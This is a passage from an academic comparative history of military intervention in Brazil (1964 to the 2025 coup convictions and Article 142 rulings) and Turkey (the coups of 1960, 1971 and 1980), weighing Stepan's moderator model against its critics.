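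Stepan's argument requires only that the officers believed their self-image, accurate or not, and that the belief affected what they did. Castello Branco's 1955 speech is good evidence of this, because he was telling fellow officers not to take power when some of them wanted to. The Institutional Act is evidence of the same kind, because it explicitly rejected Congress as a source of legitimacy. That would have been unnecessary if nobody had expected the military to seek legitimacy there.

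Moraes also argues, in Codato's summary in *Os Militares como Árbitros da Nação (II)*, that civilians often gave way to blackmail, with factions in the army threatening presidents and parties until they accepted the army's arbitration. This describes the colonels' manifesto of 1954 and the parliamentary compromise of 1961 rather well. It works less well for politicians who went to the barracks asking for a coup, as UDN leaders did repeatedly. There was both coercion and invitation, usually from different people. Stepan's phrase "civilian approval" tends to blur the difference between politicians who wanted an intervention and those who merely submitted to one.

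Moraes also denies that the interventions were neutral, arguing that civilian groups allied with particular army factions to defeat opponents who were nearly always the same. The record supports him, since in all five crises the officers who wanted to remove or exclude someone were acting against Vargas or his political heirs. Intervening repeatedly against one side is not moderation, and only Lott's coup of 1955 favoured that side. Stepan partly concedes the point in his third proposition, that politicians call on the army when newly mobilised groups alarm them. This is close to Huntington's veto coup.

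Moraes, writing as a Marxist, explains the bias by class. Stepan had already rejected one version of this explanation, by the Argentine sociologist José Nun, who saw Latin American coups as the work of armies representing the middle class. According to Bastos and Rocha, Stepan replied that the middle class was too divided for anyone to represent, and that the regime of 1964 hurt it directly by abolishing the parties, intervening in the universities and restricting civil liberties. This is evidence against the idea that officers served the middle class once in office, but class fears may still have mattered when they took power.

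The model may also leave too little room for the army's own interests. The colonels of 1954 complained about pay, and the mutiny of March 1964 alarmed officers because it threatened their authority over their men. Of the army's interests, the model's propositions mention only the wish for unity. Stepan devotes a chapter elsewhere in the book to the growth of officers' fears for their institution between 1961 and 1964. Those fears could also fit into the model as a reason why undecided officers acted when they did. But civilian approval and institutional fear both favored intervention in 1964, so the case cannot show which mattered more.

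Moraes and Stepan disagree most sharply about the 1964 coup. Stepan sees it as a break from a pattern that had worked. Moraes argues that the pattern had shown strain since the 1950s, that each intervention had made the system less stable, and that the dictatorship followed logically from treating army supervision as normal. The careers of individual officers partly support Moraes. Golbery do Couto e Silva, who drafted the colonels' manifesto of 1954, worked to block Goulart in 1961 and became the new regime's intelligence chief in 1964. General Odílio Denys, who had helped Lott protect the election in 1955, was the war minister who tried to keep Goulart out six years later. Officers like these remained partisan when they returned to barracks, and after every crisis they knew more about how to organise the next one.

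## Brazil since 1964: military rule and the dispute over a constitutional right to intervene

The officers who overthrew Goulart disagreed from the start about how long to stay in power. Some expected to remove the president, punish his allies and hand over to civilians, as the army had done before. Others wanted to remake the country's politics first. Those who wanted to stay were the stronger group by the end of 1965, and five generals in turn held the presidency until March 1985.

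After the army left office, defenders of its old claim to a moderating power based that claim on one article of the 1988 constitution. In 2022 supporters of President Jair Bolsonaro used this argument to demand that the army overturn an election he had lost. The Supreme Court has since rejected the argument and convicted Bolsonaro and several senior officers of attempting a coup.

### Why officers stopped trusting politicians to govern

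An army that removes a president and then withdraws needs someone to hand power to. Stepan argues that by 1964 officers could not see who that would be, partly because politicians had stopped believing in the system. In earlier crises, editorial writers had mostly argued over whether one man should hold office. In 1964 they also warned that public order and the constitution were breaking down. Goulart himself kept saying that he could not govern without basic changes to the rules. The parties also looked unstable, with temporary electoral alliances taking 41 percent of the vote for Congress in 1962, up from about 17 percent in 1950. None of the 26 alliances of 1958 lasted until the 1962 elections.

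Officers also feared for the army's survival. Cuba's revolutionaries had destroyed the regular army and replaced it with a militia, and a paper that circulated secretly among Brazilian officers around the start of 1964 warned of the same outcome at home. General Carlos Luiz Guedes, one of the first to send troops against Goulart, recalled that his most effective argument for uniting army and police units in Minas Gerais was that under a communist regime senior men would lose their lives and the rest their jobs. According to Stepan, officers thought Goulart was weak and would lose control of the communists whose support he used, but few thought he was a communist himself.

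Officers worried most about the sergeants. After the Second World War, the army trained its sergeants much better and left them most of the daily instruction and discipline, so privates came to look to them more than to officers. During the crisis of 1961, sergeants at several air bases stopped aircraft from taking off to act against Goulart's supporters, and some sergeants in the army refused orders to march. Goulart and Brizola then openly sought the sergeants' support. In May 1963, a speaker at a mass meeting of sergeants in Rio warned that they would act on their own if the right attempted a coup.

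Such fears gave officers a reason to keep power as well as to take it. In the older pattern, a crisis ended when a new president took over. But if the danger came from unions, radical parties and politicised sergeants, removing Goulart would not end it.

### Stepan's "new professionalism"

Officers also had to believe that they could govern, which most had doubted in 1955. Stepan explained this change in a 1973 article comparing Brazil with Peru. According to *Origins of the "New Professionalism" of the Brazilian Military* (2018), he examined how an ideology of "new professionalism" arose and how it expanded the army's role in politics.

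Stepan was answering Huntington's argument that the more professional an army becomes, the less it interferes in politics. Huntington had in mind officers who train to fight foreign armies. Their specialised skills are of little use in running a ministry, so they leave politics to politicians. Stepan pointed out that this depends on the enemy, and that when officers expect a revolution at home, better training draws the army further into politics. They have to study why people rebel, so they study wages, land, schools, inflation and political parties. They come to think of these subjects as part of their profession, and to regard a government that handles them badly as a threat to security.

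In Brazil, the main place for such study was the Superior War College, where officers and selected civilians took courses together. It opened in 1949 and, in Codato's summary of Stepan, spread the doctrine that national security ranked above formal democracy. According to Castro's *The Military and Politics in Brazil* (2000), teachers there and at other senior military schools taught officers from the mid-1950s that the "internal enemy", Brazilians who would use subversion to bring about a communist revolution, had replaced foreign armies as the chief danger.

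This professionalism may not have been entirely new. The soldier-citizen doctrine of the 1880s had already given officers a mission to civilise the country, and the generals around Vargas had taken a close interest in its development. The college's teaching also cannot by itself explain when the change came, since the college had been open for fifteen years when Goulart fell. In Peru, officers with similar training seized power in 1968 and carried out a sweeping land reform, while Brazil's generals suppressed the peasant unions. The new professionalism is therefore more useful for explaining how much officers thought they were competent to run than for explaining what they did with power.

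### October 1965: the hard line prevents a return to civilian rule

Castro, a Brazilian anthropologist, worked on a project that recorded 200 hours of interviews with officers between 1992 and 1995. He places the main division of 1964 between moderates around President Castello Branco, who followed the tradition of short corrective interventions, and a "hard line" around the army minister, General Artur da Costa e Silva. Both groups were authoritarian, but they disagreed over how long to stay in power and how deeply to change the country. Hardliners tended to be younger. They had begun their careers after the communist revolt of 1935, which the army remembered as treachery, and the Cold War had shaped their training. In Nordlinger's terms, Castello Branco meant to lead a guardian regime, but many of his subordinates wanted a ruler regime.

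Castello Branco at first kept part of his promise. After a few months he let his power to dismiss elected politicians and suspend political rights lapse, against the wishes of the hard line. He also allowed eleven states to elect governors on schedule on 3 October 1965. Opposition candidates won the two most important contests, in Guanabara and Minas Gerais, whose governors had backed the coup.

Three days later, younger officers threatened to lead the Vila Militar, the large army complex in Rio, in a revolt against the results and a government they thought was not revolutionary enough. Costa e Silva went to speak to them. He called the winners "worthless men" and promised no return to the past, to loud applause. Before the end of the month, Castello Branco issued Institutional Act No. 2, which dissolved the existing parties, ended direct elections for president and revived the powers he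 had allowed to expire. Politicians now had to work within two permitted parties, one for the government and one for the opposition. In 1967 Costa e Silva, who was not Castello Branco's choice, succeeded him.

An election had brought back the kind of politicians the coup was meant to exclude, as Huntington's account of veto coups would predict. Officers then had to accept the result or suppress it. Castello Branco might have accepted it, but he would have risked splitting the army. Before 1964, fear of a split had usually kept officers from seizing power, as in 1961. Once they held power, the same fear made it hard to leave, because any faction willing to revolt could block a withdrawal.

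### From repression to withdrawal, 1968–1985

Hardliners gained more influence in December 1968, when Costa e Silva's government issued Institutional Act No. 5 and closed Congress. Military leaders thought the police were incapable of fighting subversion, so the army and air force set up their own intelligence agencies and the navy reorganised its existing one. The years from then to 1974 were the most repressive, with censorship, torture and killings. Internal security had become a military profession in practice, and the officers who worked in it had an interest in protecting their careers and, later, in avoiding punishment for their crimes.

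General Ernesto Geisel, president from 1974, set out to liberalise the regime in what he called a "slow, gradual and safe" way. He still used emergency powers against the opposition, but he brought military hardliners under control, dismissing the army minister, Sylvio Frota, in 1977. He was the only military president to choose his own successor, João Figueiredo, who handed over to a civilian in 1985.

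Some officers had come to think that governing was bad for the army. *Civil-Military Relations and Democracy* (Stepan and Fitzpatrick 1985) reports that at least five serving generals and admirals complained of falling budgets and argued that the forces could lobby better from outside the government. Military spending had indeed fallen, from 1.4 percent of national income in 1972 to 0.7 percent in 1981. Even if hidden costs had doubled the 1981 figure, Brazil would have spent a smaller share than Argentina, Chile or Uruguay, all under military rule. The budget grievance cannot explain when the military gave up power, but it removed a common reason for officers to resist leaving.

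The army kept its organisation intact and left power with an amnesty that Congress had passed in 1979. The Supreme Court later upheld the amnesty for officials who had tortured and killed. Stepan and Fitzpatrick judged the army's prestige to be lower than at any time between 1889 and 1964. Many officers blamed civilians for this. General Leônidas Pires Gonçalves, the first army minister after the withdrawal, said in a 1992 interview that society had pushed the army into acting in 1964 and now called soldiers torturers and killers. This complaint helps officers defend the coup, but the coup did have civilian support.

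### Article 142 and the arbiter reading

Stepan and Fitzpatrick underestimated the army's lobbying when they thought it "extremely doubtful" that a new constitution would give the army as wide a political role as the earlier ones had. *Poder Moderador e Forças Armadas* (Continentino and Figueiredo, 2026) describes how the army's press office supplied a definition of the armed forces that the responsible member of the constituent assembly copied word for word. He admitted that three colonels had helped him with his report.

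Article 142 places the armed forces under the president's supreme authority and assigns them the country's defence, "the guarantee of the constitutional powers and, at the initiative of any of these," law and order. Freitas and Meyer (2024), in *Forças Armadas e a Constituição de 1988*, compare the article with earlier texts. Its drafters dropped the phrase "within the limits of the law", on which officers had once relied, and added the words about initiative. The addition looks like a restriction, since soldiers may police the country only when a civilian power asks them to.

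Some lawyers read the restriction as permission to intervene. In the version best known from the jurist Ives Gandra Martins, a branch of government that believes another has invaded its powers may call on the armed forces to settle the dispute. In another version, the president, as commander-in-chief, holds the moderating power himself and may impose his will on Congress and the courts. Both versions are weak because a 1999 law sends every request for troops through the president, so in a dispute with the Supreme Court, the president would command the arbiter. The emperor's moderating power had a similar defect.

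For most of the period after 1985, the question seemed academic. Castro wrote in 2000 that it was an exaggeration to call Brazil a democracy under military tutelage. Officers had not objected when Congress impeached President Fernando Collor in 1992, or when a civilian defence ministry replaced the separate service ministries. But Castro warned that a deep economic or social crisis might still end their obedience. Some years later, Brazil entered a decade of recession and corruption scandals, and in 2018 voters elected Bolsonaro, a former army captain who admired the military regime. Freitas and Meyer count more than 6,000 serving and retired military personnel in civilian posts under his government.

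Bolsonaro repeatedly suggested that the constitution allowed the army to intervene. The electoral court had invited the armed forces to help inspect the voting system, and they used that role to cast doubt on the electronic machines. After Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva narrowly won the election of 30 October 2022, Bolsonaro's supporters camped outside barracks for more than sixty days and demanded military intervention, which many of them said Article 142 permitted. On 8 January 2023, a week after Lula took office, they stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace.

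### The commanders' split in late 2022

By then Bolsonaro had already tried and failed to stop the transfer of power. In November and December 2022, he and his defence minister, General Paulo Sérgio Nogueira, presented the heads of the three services with proposals for emergency measures that would have prevented it. Police later found a draft decree that declared a "state of defence" to restore the fairness of the election. Continentino and Figueiredo identify the lawyer Amauri Feres Saad as one of its main drafters. Saad had published a book on Article 142 the year before, arguing that the armed forces could act to guarantee the constitutional powers even though the constitution mentions no moderating power.

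The army commander, General Marco Antônio Freire Gomes, and the air force commander, Carlos de Almeida Baptista Junior, testified that they refused. Baptista Junior said that the navy commander, Admiral Almir Garnier, had put his troops at the president's disposal, which Garnier denied. He also said that Freire Gomes had told Bolsonaro he would have to arrest him if he went ahead. Freire Gomes remembered warning the president about the legal consequences but denied threatening to arrest him. Both men had an interest in appearing firm, since neither had reported the proposals to the authorities at the time. But messages police recovered from the plotters support their claim that they refused. In them, General Walter Braga Netto, Bolsonaro's running mate, insulted both commanders for not joining and urged an ally to attack them.

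### The Supreme Court's ruling and the trials

A centre-left party had asked the Supreme Court in 2020 to rule on the arbiter reading, in the case known as ADI 6457. All eleven justices rejected it in April 2024. Dino (2024), in *Voto*, the written vote of Justice Flávio Dino, quotes the conclusions of the lead judge, Luiz Fux:

- The armed forces' task of guaranteeing the constitutional powers, law and order does not include a moderating power over the three branches.
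- The president's command of the forces is a limited power, and he may not use it to interfere in the other branches.
- Any branch may ask the president to deploy troops, but he may not deploy them against another branch.
- Troops may restore public order only against a grave and concrete threat, after ordinary means have failed, and under the continuing control of the other branches.

Fux wrote that a constitution that opens by declaring that all power comes from the people cannot be read as authorising a military intervention (Courthouse News, *Brazil high court rules army can't intervene in politics*, 2024). Dino added that Brazil has only civilian power and that the military function is subordinate to it. He also wanted the defence ministry to send the ruling to every military unit and school, because some members of the forces had picked up false ideas about Article 142.

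Sá Pessoa, in *Brazil Supreme Court strikes down military intervention thesis in symbolic vote*, calls the decision largely symbolic and notes that both of Bolsonaro's appointees joined it. The decision deprived future plotters of a respectable legal argument. But no court ruling can bind an officer who has decided to ignore the courts, and the 1964 coup went ahead without an agreed legal basis.

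In September 2025 a five-judge panel of the court voted four to one to convict Bolsonaro of attempting a coup, and sentenced him to 27 years and three months. It also convicted seven of his allies, including Braga Netto (26 years), Garnier (24 years), Bolsonaro's security adviser General Augusto Heleno (21 years) and Nogueira (19 years). No Brazilian court had previously convicted generals of that crime. Fux dissented because he thought the court lacked jurisdiction, and he voted to acquit Bolsonaro. This is compatible with his earlier vote that the constitution forbids an intervention, since a judge can hold that view and still doubt that prosecutors have proved a crime.

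A law that Congress enacted in May 2026 could lighten the sentences. It changes how judges count two of the crimes, the coup attempt and the attempt to abolish the democratic rule of law by violence, and lets prisoners move sooner to easier conditions (Martins, 2026, *Lei da Dosimetria*). The convicted officers could benefit along with Bolsonaro, since the panel found them guilty of the same offences. So could people serving sentences for the riot of 8 January (Pugliesi, 2026, *STF forma maioria pela Dosimetria que beneficia Bolsonaro*).

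The Supreme Court began an online vote on the law on 4 December 2026, and *Brazil Court Tests Law Cutting Coup Terms* (Silva, 2026) says voting will stay open until 15 December. By 6 December, six justices, a majority, had voted to uphold the law. Bolsonaro was then serving his sentence under house arrest, and *Majority of Brazil's top court backs law…* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that nobody yet knew how much the law would shorten it.

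Congress has not changed the disputed wording of Article 142, although Continentino and Figueiredo want it to. A proposed amendment to the article that is ready for a Senate vote concerns only the use of retirement as a disciplinary penalty. Another, on the conditions under which serving soldiers may stand for election, has not moved since March 2025, according to Senate records. The government has also shown little willingness to confront the military. Congresso em Foco's *lula quer paz com os militares* describes Lula seeking peace with the forces, offering 53 billion reais for defence projects and leaving in place the Cold War doctrines still taught in military schools.

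### Why the coup failed

The plotters acted as if everything depended on the army commander, Freire Gomes. The army has most of the troops, and Garnier's marines could not have held the country without it. Bolsonaro had appointed all three commanders, so his failure was not due to opponents whom an earlier government had put in the top posts. If Freire Gomes had shared Garnier's reported views, Bolsonaro might well have issued the decree, whether or not the resulting regime would have survived.

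The refusal of two commanders to take part in a coup is weak evidence that officers had stopped believing in the doctrine. Only weeks earlier, on 11 November 2022, all three commanders had signed a public statement that described the armed forces as a moderating presence at the most important moments in Brazil's history. The two who refused could evidently believe in a moderating role and still decide that the situation did not call for it.

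The change since 1964 is much clearer among civilians. Before the coup, much of the civilian elite called for the army to act. In 2022 the speaker of the lower house, an ally of Bolsonaro's, accepted Lula's victory on election night. President Biden congratulated Lula the same evening, whereas President Johnson had congratulated the men who overthrew Goulart. The crowds outside the barracks were large, but they were not the people whose approval, in Stepan's account, had reassured hesitant officers. Officers also remembered, as Leônidas complained, that the civilians who had invited the army in had later disowned it.

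Stepan's model would therefore have predicted the refusals, and the lack of elite support is probably the main reason they were likely. It did not guarantee them, because Garnier faced the same public opinion and, according to Baptista Junior, offered his troops.

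## Turkey from 1960 to 1983: three interventions and the powers the army kept

Turkey's armed forces forced elected governments out of office in 1960, 1971 and 1980. Each time, the country held a general election within about three years and civilians returned to office, unlike in Brazil after 1964. But the army never withdrew completely. At the end of 1983, the leader of the 1980 coup was president, the top commanders sat on a council that advised the cabinet, and the constitution protected the junta from prosecution. Scholars disagree about whether the officers left because they valued democracy or because they could not agree among themselves to stay.

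### Kemalism and the duty to protect the republic

Kemalism, the official ideology of the Turkish republic, is named after Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the general who led the war of independence after the First World War and became the first president in 1923. He wanted to replace the Ottoman Empire with a modern, Western and secular nation-state. In 1924 his government abolished the caliphate, the religious office that the Ottoman sultans had held, and closed the religious schools. Kemalists also insisted that Turkey was one nation under one central government, and the army suppressed a large Kurdish revolt in 1925. Officers came to regard political Islam and Kurdish separatism as threats to the state.

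Atatürk did not want soldiers in politics. According to Mooney's *Military Intervention, Kemalism, and Politics in Turkey* (1991), he barred serving officers from sitting in parliament and never appeared in uniform after becoming president. But he and his successor, İsmet İnönü, were both war heroes, and until 1950 men with a military background held at least a fifth of the seats in parliament. Fevzi Çakmak, chief of the general staff until 1944, kept the army loyal, and in return the government let him run it without interference. According to the political scientist Eldem, officers' belief that they must defend the republican regime as well as the nation dates from these years of one-party rule.

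Until 1950, officers could easily obey the government because former officers led it and shared the army's beliefs. That year the Democrat Party defeated İnönü's Republican People's Party (CHP) in a free election, and officers had to obey politicians with a different background.

The army's claim to be a guardian also had a basis in law. Article 35 of the Internal Service Law of January 1961 gave the armed forces the duty "to guard and protect the Turkish homeland and the Republic of Turkey", as the constitution defines that republic (translation from ASSAM's *Article 35 Must Be Contemporary*, 2013). A parliamentary report, Türkiye Büyük Millet Meclisi's *Sözleşmeli Erbaş ve Er Kanunu ile Bazı Kanunlarda Değişiklik Yapılmasına Dair Kanun* (2013), shows that the clause repeated Article 34 of a 1935 law, changing only its name for the constitution.

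Officers cited this duty in all three interventions. The junta of 1960 invoked the 1935 article when it dissolved parliament, and a few months later re-enacted the article in its own Internal Service Law. In 1971 the commanders cited the same duty when they threatened to take over the government, and the junta of 1980 named the Internal Service Law in its first communiqué.

This was a weak legal argument. The article did not specify who decides when the republic is in danger, or explicitly allow soldiers to remove a government to protect it. The 1961 constitution outranked the article and, as *The Turkish Constitution as Amended* shows, forbade anyone to exercise state authority that did not come from the constitution. Like Brazil's clauses on law and order, the article gave officers an argument but cannot explain when they acted, since it had been in force for twenty-five years before the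 first coup.

### The coup of 27 May 1960

The Democrat Party's leader, Adnan Menderes, governed for ten years. His party distrusted the generals it inherited. Soon after taking office, it retired 16 of them and 150 colonels, following rumours that senior commanders had offered İnönü their support on election night. It then tried to win over the remaining commanders with promotions and seats in parliament.

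This protected the government from its generals but angered younger officers. Turkey had joined NATO in 1952, and officers who spoke English and had trained in modern warfare expected the army to modernise and promote them. Instead, party loyalty decided careers, and inflation reduced the value of their pay. In 1955 a few junior officers in Ankara and Istanbul formed a secret organisation. Some of its members worked in the army's personnel department, where they could post allies to the military academy, the presidential guard and other useful units.

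The government meanwhile became more repressive. It censored newspapers, and in April 1960 its members of parliament set up a committee to investigate the opposition. According to *Turkey in the Triangle of the 1950–1960 Era, the 1960 Military Coup* (Eryilmaz, 2014), the committee could also investigate and prosecute judges, universities and the armed forces. CHP leaders thought the government wanted an excuse to ban their party, and students demonstrated in both cities. The plotters were furious that their commanders let the government use troops against the students.

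On 27 May they seized key sites in Ankara and Istanbul, arrested the president, the ministers and the chief of the general staff, and announced the coup on the radio. They said they had acted "in order to avert fratricide" and promised early elections. They had almost no senior officers, so they chose General Cemal Gürsel, the commander of land forces, as their leader and flew him in from İzmir. Gürsel had known of the plotting but had not joined it. His rank mattered because the commander of the Third Army in eastern Turkey refused to support the coup until he heard that Gürsel led it.

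Civilian support for the coup was strong among the educated but weak elsewhere. CHP leaders and many professors, journalists and civil servants were relieved, and within days seven law professors from Istanbul University were drafting a constitution for the junta. But the Democrats had won three elections in a row and still had a large following. Esen concludes that public opinion did not decide the outcome of this coup or the later attempts. That is compatible with Stepan's account of Brazil, which concerns the approval of civilian elites, since much of the elite in Ankara and Istanbul had turned against Menderes before the army did.

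### The purge of the fourteen

The officers called their junta the National Unity Committee. Only five of its 38 members were generals. Gürsel became president, prime minister, defence minister and chief of the general staff, but he did not control the committee, which soon divided over how long to stay in power.

The more radical members, whose best-known figure was Colonel Alparslan Türkeş, wanted at least four years in power to carry out social and economic reforms. They thought an early election would put the CHP in power, and they considered the CHP corrupt. The moderates, many of them higher in rank, wanted to write a new constitution and hand over to civilians.

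İnönü lobbied the moderates, calling for elections in the autumn of 1960, while the Democrat Party's leaders were still in prison and before their supporters could reorganise. He also assured Gürsel that he would not run against him for president, which gave Gürsel a good chance of keeping the post under civilian rule.

The dispute reached a crisis over a law to create a constituent assembly. Eryilmaz explains that the law needed four-fifths of the committee's votes, so the radicals could block it. By then some members so feared arrest by their colleagues that they would not sleep in the same place two nights running. On 13 November 1960 Gürsel dissolved the committee, formed a new one without Türkeş and thirteen other radicals, and posted the fourteen to embassies abroad. The remaining members passed the law a month later.

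Many junior officers regarded the purge as a second coup. The committee had also forced about 5,000 officers into early retirement, which made those who remained fear for their careers. In 1961 officers outside the committee formed a secret group, the Armed Forces Union. In June Gürsel tried to remove one of its leaders, the air force commander İrfan Tansel, but gave way when the union sent him an ultimatum. From then on the union had more power than the committee.

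### Trials, executions and the constitution of 1961

A special court tried 592 members and officials of the old government on Yassıada, an island in the Sea of Marmara. On 15 September 1961 it sentenced fifteen to death. The committee confirmed three of the sentences, and the authorities hanged Menderes, his foreign minister Fatin Rüştü Zorlu and his finance minister Hasan Polatkan within two days. A general election followed a month later.

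In July 1961 about 62 percent of voters approved a new constitution, although nobody had been free to campaign for the banned Democrat Party. The constituent assembly that drafted it consisted of the committee and a civilian chamber, from which the law excluded everyone who had supported the old government's "unconstitutional" policies. The CHP and its sympathisers had a majority there and wrote many of their own demands into the text. They had suffered under a government that could pass any law it liked, so they added a second chamber of parliament, a constitutional court, independent judges and stronger individual rights.

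Eryilmaz argues that the coup, an undemocratic act, produced Turkey's most democratic constitution. The constitution did protect citizens better than its predecessor, but its liberal provisions came largely from the CHP's 1959 programme, and the assembly that adopted them excluded supporters of the country's largest party. The preamble justified the coup as the nation's use of its "right to resist" a government that had lost its legality, but did not specify who could decide whether a later government had lost its legality.

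The officers secured several powers before they left, some in the constitution and others outside it.

The National Security Council brought ministers and military leaders under the president to advise the cabinet on security. Critics usually describe it as a way for the military to supervise civilians. Esen thinks it was also meant to calm junior officers by showing them that politicians now had to listen to the army. Speaking for the army on the council also strengthened the generals against their subordinates.

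The constitution made the chief of the general staff answerable to the prime minister instead of the defence minister, which put him roughly level with ministers. It gave the committee's members lifetime seats in the new Senate. A temporary article barred courts from hearing any claim about decisions the committee made before the assembly met in January 1961.

On 24 October 1961, after the election, the commanders made the party leaders sign the Çankaya Protocol, which committed them to support Gürsel for president, not to reinstate the officers whom the junta had retired, and not to seek an amnesty for the prisoners of Yassıada. Parliament elected Gürsel two days later. His two successors, Cevdet Sunay in 1966 and Fahri Korutürk in 1973, had also been senior commanders, so a former officer was head of state until 1980.

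OYAK, the armed forces' pension fund, also dates from 1961. It collected contributions from officers' salaries and gave officers loans and extra retirement benefits. It invested the money in industry and grew into one of Turkey's large business groups, with a stake in the factory that built Renault cars. Low pay had helped to cause the coup, so a fund that raised officers' incomes might make another less likely. Ahmet Kemal, a critic of the army, wrote about OYAK in 1984 in MERIP, a magazine about the Middle East. He saw the fund and generals' seats on company boards as part of a deal between soldiers and politicians over how to divide the country's wealth, and argued that they did not turn generals into capitalists.

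### The colonels' revolts of 1962 and 1963

The election of October 1961 nearly caused another coup. The CHP came first with 37 percent of the vote, but the parties that claimed to be the Democrats' heirs together won a majority, led by the Justice Party with 35 percent. Officers in the Istanbul branch of the Armed Forces Union signed an agreement to seize power before parliament could meet. Sunay, then chief of the general staff, dissuaded them by promising that the new members would accept the constitution, Gürsel as president and İnönü as prime minister. That promise was kept through the Çankaya Protocol.

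Some colonels were still dissatisfied, led by Talat Aydemir, the commander of the military academy, who thought İnönü too old to govern. Thirty-seven of the 59 generals and colonels at a meeting on 9 February 1962 signed another call for a coup. Sunay and Tansel opposed it, so nothing happened. Sunay told Aydemir in private that the army could intervene only if İnönü died or resigned. Sunay did more than any other general to protect the civilian government, but even he evidently did not think intervention was wrong in principle.

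On 22 February the government retired Aydemir, and he revolted. His cadets and several units in Ankara, including the presidential guard, surrounded parliament and the presidential palace but entered neither. The general staff hesitated to fight him because many junior officers disliked the government. İnönü refused to negotiate and pressed the generals to resist. Sunay then declared on the radio that the army opposed the revolt. Officers in Istanbul who had meant to join stayed out, and Aydemir surrendered after midnight.

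Aydemir attempted another coup in May 1963, although he was now a civilian with few troops. His men captured Ankara's radio station and broadcast a declaration in his name, so listening officers could tell that no serving general was behind it. Loyal troops soon retook the station. İnönü's government expelled every cadet from the academy, and the state executed Aydemir in 1964.

Esen uses these events to argue that a coup depends largely on what each officer expects the others to do. In 1960 a small group gave the impression of having won, so others joined it. Aydemir had a good deal of sympathy in 1962 but could not create the same impression. Esen also thinks İnönü's part in 1962 disproves the view that civilians have little influence once a coup has begun.

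### The memorandum of 12 March 1971

The Justice Party's new leader, Süleyman Demirel, won the election of 1965 with 53 percent of the vote. He cooperated with the senior generals, who shared his hatred of communism, and supported Sunay's election as president. He won again in 1969 but then lost control of events. Strikes spread, and in June 1970 workers held huge demonstrations in Istanbul and the nearby province of Kocaeli. Left-wing students robbed banks, and right-wing militants attacked the left. Part of his party rebelled over the budget, and a shortage of foreign currency forced him to devalue the lira in August.

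Some army and air force officers concluded that parliament could not bring development or social justice. They had read socialist journals and wanted a revolutionary council to govern without parties. The air force commander, Muhsin Batur, and the land forces commander, Faruk Gürler, reportedly gave their plan tacit approval. But when the group met on 9 March 1971, Gürler objected to an immediate coup, and Batur then refused to go ahead.

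Memduh Tağmaç, the chief of the general staff, knew of the plot through the intelligence service. He did not want to govern, but he feared that junior officers would act on their own if the commanders did nothing. On 12 March he and the commanders of the three services issued a memorandum in which they called for a strong reforming government and threatened to take power if one was not formed. Neither the president nor the opposition leaders defended Demirel, and he resigned the same day.

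Parliament stayed open, but the commanders chose the next prime minister, Nihat Erim, a CHP member with good contacts in the army. He appointed experts from outside politics to carry out reforms. The commanders purged the officers behind the 9 March plot, and in April the government declared martial law in eleven provinces. The authorities closed the Workers' Party and arrested union leaders, writers and professors. The prisoners included two of the lawyers who had helped write the 1961 constitution. Eleven reformist ministers resigned, and Erim formed a second cabinet. Four governments in all held office before the October 1973 election.

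Under these governments, parliament cut back the rights gained ten years earlier. In September 1971 it amended 35 articles of the constitution. The amended text allowed the state to restrict basic rights to protect national security and public order, and let the cabinet take over the management of universities. It also named the commanders of the three services as members of the National Security Council, where the original had mentioned only representatives of the armed forces. A martial law act of May 1971, *Sıkıyönetim Kanunu* (1971), gave local commanders the powers of the police wherever martial law applied.

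Politicians regained some power in 1973, when parliament rejected the commanders' candidate for president and the commanders accepted the result. Gürler had left the army to stand with their support, but Demirel and the new CHP leader, Bülent Ecevit, agreed to oppose him. Parliament elected Korutürk, a retired admiral, so a former officer still held the post.

### The coup of 12 September 1980

None of the governments after 1973 could restore order. Gangs of the left and right killed several thousand people in the second half of the 1970s. In December 1979 the commanders sent President Korutürk a letter demanding that the parties cooperate. In 1980 parliament voted more than a hundred times without electing a president. The commanders took power on 12 September 1980. This time the whole operation followed the chain of command, under the chief of the general staff, Kenan Evren.

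It is disputed how hard the army tried to stop the violence before the coup, because it already had martial-law powers in many provinces and the killings fell sharply once it governed. *The Turkish Military and Democracy towards the 12 September 1980 Coup* examines the charge that officers deliberately held back to prepare the way for a coup. It concludes, more mildly, that once officers were seriously considering an intervention, from mid-1979, they were less willing to fight terrorism energetically or to look for solutions within the democratic system. The fall in violence does not prove that the army had held back, because the junta could also arrest people on a scale that no elected government had attempted.

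The junta consisted of Evren and the commanders of the army, navy, air force and gendarmerie. It dissolved parliament, detained the party leaders and later closed all the parties. Turkish politicians and newspapers commonly say that the authorities detained about 650,000 people, tried 230,000 and executed 50. Torture was widespread. *Role of the Military in Turkish Politics* (Terzić, 2011) compares the coup's range and consequences with those of Turkey's move to multiparty politics in 1946.

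Many people accepted the 1980 coup because they were tired of the violence, but the army had fewer organised allies than before. According to Kemal's article in MERIP, the officers relied on the CHP and the universities in 1960, on a cabinet of experts in 1971, and only on individuals who shared their ideas in 1980. He attributes this decline to the army's habit of blaming its partners whenever a crisis returned. The junta's decision to shut down the CHP along with every other party gives his argument some support.

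The constitution of 1982 undid much of the earlier liberal one. Its preamble presents the coup as the army's answer to "a call from the Turkish Nation" as civil war approached (*Constitution of the Republic of Turkey* (1982)). The constitution required the cabinet to give priority to the decisions of the National Security Council, where five commanders now outnumbered the prime minister and three ministers, with the president as chair. It gave the president much greater powers of appointment, banned the old party leaders from politics for ten years and protected the junta from prosecution.

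In November 1982 more than 91 percent of voters approved the constitution, and the same vote made Evren president for seven years. The result is a poor measure of support, because the junta had forbidden criticism of the constitution and a defeat would have prolonged military rule. The junta also vetted parties and candidates for the November 1983 election and let only three parties compete. Voters rejected the party led by a retired general and chose Turgut Özal's Motherland Party, although Evren had spoken against it. The junta let Özal take office but lifted martial law only gradually.

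| Intervention | Trigger | Civilian support | Time to next general election | Main powers kept or gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Repression of the CHP; anger of junior officers | CHP, universities, much of the press | 17 months | National Security Council, presidency, Senate seats, immunity, OYAK |
| 1971 | Strikes and violence; plot by radical officers | Part of the CHP; experts who joined the cabinet | 31 months | Named seats for commanders on the council; wider martial-law powers |
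| 1980 | Mass political killing; deadlock in parliament | Wide acceptance but few organised allies | 38 months | Stronger council, Evren's presidency, immunity, bans on politicians |

### Did the army leave willingly?

Some scholars argue that officers gave up power because they believed in democracy. In the best-known statement of this view, *The military and democracy in the third Turkish Republic*, Heper and Güney (1996) argue that the army intervened mainly to restore order and protect the secular regime. On this view, officers had no reason to stay in power once they had done so. *The Military and Politics In Turkey* similarly calls the interventions reluctant and says that the officer corps itself undertook each return to barracks. Mooney credits Atatürk's repeated warnings against military interference in government.

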